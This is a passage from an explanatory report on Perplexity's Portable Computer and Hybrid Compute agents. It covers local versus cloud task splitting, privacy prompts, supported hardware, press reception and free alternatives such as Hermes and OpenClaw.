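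If the local model then couldn't work out how many customers a price rise would drive away, it might propose sending a frontier model the same summary, including the 60% figure. This time the founder would see the summary before it was sent. If she refused, Perplexity's servers would have received none of her findings. If she approved, the cloud would get much the same information as in the hybrid version, though probably without the rest of the task.

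Hybrid Compute should produce a better plan because a frontier model writes it. A 27-billion-parameter model might not separate regular customers from tourists. Perplexity staff told reporters that tasks like these were impossible in a fully local setup. This seems to conflict with Portable Computer, which the company had released a week earlier and which can also combine private files with web searches. The local version may do the job worse, but the demonstration didn't compare the two.

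Hybrid Compute also uses credits every time it runs. Staff said the credits pay for "the orchestration and the delegation", while work on the Mac is free. A Pro subscriber with no credits could finish the pottery task on a DGX Spark but probably couldn't start it with Hybrid Compute.

### The models on the Mac

Hybrid Compute launched with three local models: Google's small Gemma 4 E4B, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B, and a version of the Qwen model that Perplexity post-trained and recommends. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, which makes it a reasonable choice for a subagent, since a subagent receives a defined piece of work and doesn't have to plan the whole task. Perplexity offers Hybrid Compute on any Apple silicon Mac with macOS 15 or later, including those with 8 gigabytes of memory. These machines can't hold the Qwen model, so Gemma is presumably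 included for them.

Gemma also gives customers an alternative to a Chinese model. When VentureBeat asked whether companies and governments objected to Qwen, Staff replied that Perplexity can evaluate an open-weight model itself and that a local model sends no data abroad. This addresses concerns about where data goes, but is less reassuring about whether a model might behave badly in ways an evaluation didn't catch. Staff did add that the Mac's sandbox stops forbidden actions and asks the user about them. Both of Portable Computer's confirmed launch models derive from Qwen. A customer who can't use Chinese models would need Nemotron or the option to bring another model, which Tom's Guide described in August as still to come.

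On 20 October, Perplexity added a local mode to its Mac app that, like Portable Computer, runs tasks on the user's own machine. Voorhees (2026) writes in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* that users can now start a task either in the cloud or on the Mac. The local mode runs Qwen 3.6 or PPLX Pro, a version of Qwen that Perplexity post-trained. If this is the same 35-billion-parameter model, it takes up about 17.5 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter. The 36 gigabytes that Perplexity recommends would leave enough for macOS, other programs and a long context.

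The Mac's local mode probably plans whole tasks with a model that has 3 billion active parameters, while Portable Computer uses a dense model with 27 billion. The Mac's model should generate text faster but may plan less well. Perplexity doesn't appear to have published a comparison.

Voorhees also reports that the model and agent work whether or not the Mac is online. His claim is more definite than Perplexity's release notes, but he doesn't describe testing it. He writes that the local mode, with the user's permission, uses cloud models for some jobs, including browsing the web and using online apps. In that mode, the pottery founder might have to approve a request just to look up competitors' prices.

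### How the hybrid plan changed

Perplexity had announced a different version of Hybrid Compute in June, at the Computex trade show in Taiwan. In *Perplexity automatically distributes AI computing power between device and cloud*, Riethmüller described a compact model on the user's machine that would decide which parts of a request stayed there and which went to a frontier model, so users wouldn't have to choose in advance. Perplexity presented the system with Intel, said it would also run on other hardware such as Nvidia's RTX Spark, and promised it for July.

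The version released on 1 September was late and ran only on Apple's chips. A frontier model in the cloud now divides the task, a job the June plan gave to a model on the device. A new prompt also lets users keep flagged files on the Mac, according to *Perplexity can now split your tasks between the cloud and local AI* (Gangwar, 2026).

The first change weakens privacy because the request reaches the cloud before anything on the device has divided it up. A local router could in principle have kept the whole pottery question in the studio. But a compact model might have divided tasks badly, and a frontier model is likely to do it better.

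The second change partly makes up for it. Under the June plan, a user might never have known that the router had misjudged a file. Users still don't have to sort their files beforehand, because the software looks for personal data and prompts them only when it finds some. Perplexity hasn't publicly explained either change. One plausible reason for the prompt is that the company's classifier makes too many mistakes to be relied on alone.

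Riethmüller complained in June that Perplexity had not explained how the router would recognise sensitive data, which metadata would still reach Perplexity's servers, or how much memory the models would need. Perplexity has since named the local models and published a classifier for detecting personal information, but it has not answered the question about metadata. When reporters asked about training on customers' data, a spokesperson said Perplexity was "not using it for post training" and promised details about non-enterprise accounts later.

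### New platforms for Portable Computer

Portable Computer probably did not support RTX graphics cards at launch, although some August reports, including Gizmodo's, said it did. On the morning of the launch, Nvidia described that support as still to come. *Perplexity Portable Computer needs 24GB VRAM* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces Perplexity's announcement on X that day, which mentions only the DGX Spark.

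In its post for the IFA trade show, Nvidia described the app as available on RTX cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory under Linux, with Windows "coming soon". Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows* dates the Windows statement to 3 September. Official support for RTX cards on Linux therefore seems to have arrived within nine days of the launch. The reporters may have heard the full list of planned machines at the briefing and assumed they were all ready. Some owners of RTX cards may have run the app earlier, but Nvidia was in the best position to know what it supported.

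Perplexity added Windows support in mid-September through its existing Windows app, with the same 24-gigabyte minimum. Tom's Hardware reports that the Windows version added scheduled recurring tasks and local MCP servers for desktop apps. A local MCP server can link the agent to a program on the same PC, so the data doesn't have to pass through an outside service as it does with Slack. However, if the harness lists every server's tools in the prompt, adding several servers will use up some of the space that Perplexity saved by converting its own connectors.

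Popular AI found that PPLX 27B was the only local model on Windows, while Nvidia had named Qwen 3.8 27B as an example. The two accounts are compatible because the announcement carried in Geekzone's *Perplexity portable computer is now available on Windows* (2026) describes the example as a Qwen model "post-trained to work with Perplexity Computer", which fits PPLX 27B.

In mid-September, Nvidia still expected support for the DGX Station, its larger and more powerful desktop machine, to arrive soon. On 22 September, Popular AI still listed Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as coming soon. There is no clear evidence that either has arrived since.

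A third possible addition is AMD support, which would matter more to people on a budget. According to the headline of a Popular AI buying guide, *Perplexity Portable Computer now runs on AMD*, the product was no longer limited to Nvidia hardware by late September. Neither AMD nor Perplexity appears to have confirmed this, so anyone considering a cheaper AMD machine should check with Perplexity first.

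### The line-up in December 2026

On a Mac, the products have largely become different ways to start a task in one app. In its release notes of 6 November, reproduced by Releasebot, Perplexity calls the local mode "fully local Computer on Mac". It also introduces Teammates, agents that take on an ongoing job instead of waiting for each new prompt. The table shows what each kind of machine could run in early December, judging by announcements up to then.

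| Machine | Cloud agent | Hybrid Compute | Local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple silicon Mac | Yes | Yes, with macOS 15 or later | Yes, with 36 GB of memory recommended |
| Intel Mac | Yes | No | No |
| DGX Spark | Yes | Not announced | Yes |
| Windows or Linux PC with a 24 GB Nvidia RTX card | Yes | Not announced | Yes |
| PC with an AMD chip and no such card | Yes | Not announced | Unconfirmed |

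Perplexity has not announced a way for owners of Nvidia machines to let a frontier model plan a task while a local model handles the private files. For a frontier model to plan the whole task, they have to use the cloud agent and upload any files it needs.

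## How reviewers and users received it

Nobody outside Perplexity and Nvidia appears to have published a hands-on test of Portable Computer by early December 2026. Most coverage dates from launch week and relies on the press briefing or Perplexity's announcement. Its writers could judge the design, the price and the company, but not how well the agent works.

### Opinions from launch week

Caswell of Tom's Guide welcomed the permission prompt. She thought the division of work between local and cloud models was probably the most interesting part of the product, and argued that a local system becomes much less private if it "quietly falls back to the cloud" when a task gets difficult. She noted that users don't have to choose a privacy mode or write routing rules. That is convenient at home, but the consultants who criticised the product on behalf of companies wanted rules that someone could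 set in advance.

The most common complaint was the price of the hardware. Gangwar, writing for Android Authority, put it at $5,000, and Caswell called it "a fairly expensive catch". Two other outlets compared the DGX Spark with a $900 Mac mini, a popular machine for running agents. The Spark cost about five times as much according to Gizmodo's *Perplexity Launches Local AI Model That Will Run on Your GPU*, and nearly six times as much according to Ubergizmo's *Perplexity Portable Computer Brings Offline AI With Zero Monthly Fees* (2026). After Nvidia's October price rise, it would cost nearly eight times as much.

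The comparison makes the Mac mini look somewhat cheaper than it is. An agent on a basic Mac mini usually relies on a model in the cloud, so its owner also pays for tokens or credits. With light use, though, those charges would take years to equal the price difference.

Gizmodo was the most sceptical about Perplexity itself, calling it "a largely forgotten player in the AI space" that hoped to regain some relevance. But the company's annualised revenue had roughly tripled since January. Perplexity had given up on the mass consumer market and was selling agents to people who would pay for them, so its revenue could grow even if most of the public had forgotten it.

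Gizmodo pointed out that customers get far fewer models than the 19 Perplexity promoted with the original Computer. Cloud models are still available for single steps, but the local model has to plan the task and do most of the work.

The most favourable independent opinion came from Quijano, the analyst at Jon Peddie Research. He praised the simple installation and considered it as important as the model, because it lets experts in fields other than software use local AI. His firm believes in local AI for its privacy, lower cost of ownership, control and consistent performance. Local performance is more consistent because a cloud provider can replace a model or slow down when its servers are busy, while a model on the user's own machine stays the same until the user updates it.

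His point about cost is weaker, since paying per token for a similar hosted model can cost less than the electricity to run one locally. He acknowledged that the number of people with suitable hardware is "not yet massive", and urged Perplexity and Nvidia to support larger local models.

Even favourable commentators accept that the local models are much less capable than frontier models. Quijano writes that Qwen models of this size can't match much larger cloud models, and says this is why the design is hybrid. In its launch post, Nvidia suggests local models for everyday tasks and cloud models for complex work. Caswell concluded that Portable Computer isn't ready to replace a cloud chatbot for most people, but thought it would matter more to enthusiasts, developers and companies that already own powerful Nvidia machines.

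### Common mistakes in the coverage

The most misleading claim is that there is no monthly fee. Users need a Perplexity plan, which costs at least $20 a month. Ubergizmo has "Zero Monthly Fees" in its headline, but its article says only that there are no monthly *token* fees and doesn't mention the plan. Gizmodo describes the hardware as "a one-time fee" and doesn't mention the plan either.

VentureBeat and Android Authority promised "zero token costs" in their headlines, but that holds only for tasks that stay on the device.

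Ubergizmo also describes the agent as running "locally offline" while it sends reports to Slack and works with Gmail, but the agent needs an internet connection to use those services.

The hardware requirements caused confusion. Ubergizmo calls the necessary equipment "enterprise-grade", but a GeForce RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020, has enough memory. Nuñez describes the minimum as roughly an RTX 3090 or newer, which could lead a buyer to the wrong card. The RTX 5080 is two generations newer but doesn't qualify because it has only 16 gigabytes of memory.

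Nuñez also writes that the product runs on "hardware users already own". Some developers and gamers do own suitable hardware, but Caswell and Quijano both thought that most people didn't.

### Few signs of real use

HotHardware promised more coverage once its writer had a chance to test Portable Computer. Quijano's colleagues, who had already been experimenting with a DGX Spark, planned to report on downloading, installing and using the agent. Neither follow-up seems to have appeared. TechSpot's article, labelled a "first look", only summarises the briefing and Perplexity's benchmark figures.

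Later releases drew little further evaluation. Geekzone's September coverage of the Windows version repeated the announcement, including its claim that users don't need to research models or configure complex software. When the local mode for Macs arrived in October, Voorhees explained that it would keep data on the Mac and make a subscriber's credits last longer, but he didn't report trying it.

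Reviewers assessed some of the hardware in November. Frye (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review*, called the DGX Spark expensive but among the most impressive pieces of technology he had encountered. The headline verdict of Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC* was that the machine is "brilliant" but "the AI tax is optional" for most people. Both reviews cover computers that can run many different agents, so they offer little guidance on whether to choose Perplexity's.

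User reports are just as scarce. There seem to be no discussions of Portable Computer on Hacker News or Nvidia's developer forum, although DGX Spark owners have posted detailed measurements of Qwen models on the forum. This may be because people who enjoy tuning a model by hand are the least likely to pay for a product that does it for them, or because few people have both a suitable machine and a Perplexity plan.

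Buyers can't yet learn from an independent source how long installation takes or how often the agent requests cloud help in an ordinary day. The launch demonstrations don't provide this information either. They featured a hypothetical investor and a startup founder played by Perplexity's Nate Kupp.

### The argument for free alternatives

People who already run local models can get most of the same parts without a subscription. Qwen 3.8 27B and the software that runs it are free to download, and there are several free harnesses. The best known are OpenClaw and Hermes, from the AI company Nous Research. Hermes remembers information between sessions and creates reusable skills, though it scored lower than Portable Computer in Perplexity's own office-work test when both used the same Qwen model.

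In June, two months before the launch, Georgi Gerganov described such a setup in a Hacker News comment quoted by Willison (2026). Gerganov created llama.cpp, the program that Portable Computer uses to run its model on Windows. He had used the previous 27-billion-parameter Qwen model almost daily for about six weeks, on either a Mac with an M2 Ultra chip or a PC with an RTX 5090. He ran it in the free Pi harness, with nearly everything stripped out and a short system prompt to bring the model closer to his own style.

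Gerganov gave it small, routine software maintenance jobs and found it "definitely a helpful tool", though he said that it did "nothing really impressive". He mentioned no particular failures, and thought he would use it much more if reviewing other people's code didn't take so much of his time. But few people know as much about running local models as he does, so his success doesn't show that an accountant could do the same.

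Caswell, like Perplexity at the launch, argues that Portable Computer spares users the work of configuring the separate parts and getting them to run together. This is the best reason to pay for it, but free products are also becoming easier to install.

In early September, Nvidia announced simpler local setup for all three agents. With one click, Hermes can detect the graphics card, choose a suitable model and settings, and start the model. The feature was available on Windows about two weeks before Portable Computer was.

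| | Portable Computer | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the software | Perplexity plan, from $20 a month | Free | Free |
| Easier local setup on Windows | From mid-September | From early September | Through OpenClaw's Windows app |
| Setup on the DGX Spark | One installation | Nvidia guide, with one-click setup planned | Nvidia guide |
| Nvidia's measure of popularity | None given | "Used by millions" | More than 380,000 stars on GitHub |

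Other free options include Unsloth's desktop app, released in August, which runs and trains local models, searches the web, executes code and connects to agents. A buyer who only wants to avoid downloading and tuning a model by hand therefore has less reason to pay Perplexity than the launch coverage suggested.

Portable Computer still has some advantages once the model is running, chiefly its always-on sandbox. It also comes with connectors that Perplexity maintains, and the Windows version added Microsoft Outlook, OneDrive and Word. OpenClaw's large community builds tools and skills for many kinds of work, but users have to decide which to trust. For someone with confidential files and little technical knowledge, the sandbox alone may be worth $20 a month.

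The people who most need a ready-made product like Portable Computer often don't own the hardware to run it. Many DGX Spark owners are developers who could follow Nvidia's guides instead. Windows support helps Perplexity reach gamers who have a powerful graphics card but may never have run a model. But those gamers can also install Hermes with one click, so Perplexity has to persuade them that its connectors, sandbox and retrained model are worth paying for.

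### What free software can do with larger models

Free tools also give DGX Spark owners a wider choice of models. In August, Nvidia promoted Laguna S 2.1, a coding model with 118 billion parameters that runs on a single machine. At four bits per parameter, it takes up about 59 gigabytes, less than half the DGX Spark's memory. Portable Computer's launch models are less than a quarter as big so that they also fit on a 24-gigabyte card.

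Someone with two DGX Sparks can run DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and needs about 142 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, too much for one machine. Nvidia's software connects the machines and divides the work between them. Perplexity told reporters at the briefing that it wasn't working on support for groups of DGX Sparks, but it didn't rule that out.

A second DGX Spark costs another $6,995, and a larger model isn't always better. In Tunguz's test, DeepSeek's answers scored no higher on average than Qwen's. But a user of a free harness can try both models and keep whichever works better.

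Nvidia's free PAIR tool also lets several ordinary PCs share the work by sending each request to whichever computer on a home network has capacity. If Hermes divides a crowded inbox among subagents, for example, they don't all have to wait for one graphics card. PAIR works with Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running local models. Perplexity plans to support users' own models and servers, which might eventually give its customers some of the same freedom.

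### How many people use it

Public evidence doesn't clearly show how many people use Portable Computer. Nvidia opened its September announcement by calling Portable Computer, Hermes and OpenClaw some of "the most widely used agent apps", but it gave popularity figures only for the other two. Portable Computer was only about a week old, so the description may have reflected the popularity of Perplexity's other agents.

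The figures for the free agents are also poor measures of local use. Hermes works with both cloud and local models, so many of its millions of users may never have run a model on their own machine. People can star a GitHub project to mark it as interesting without installing it.

Perplexity's rising revenue doesn't show how users received Portable Computer either. It covers the whole company, and Perplexity earns no credit revenue from work done on the device. A Max subscriber pays the same subscription whether they use Portable Computer every day or never open it.

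Quijano had the impression that Perplexity wanted to learn how people used its models on 24-gigabyte machines before deciding how to expand. He expected the company to decide whether to support several models at once on larger workstations based on how complex the work was that people wanted to do locally.
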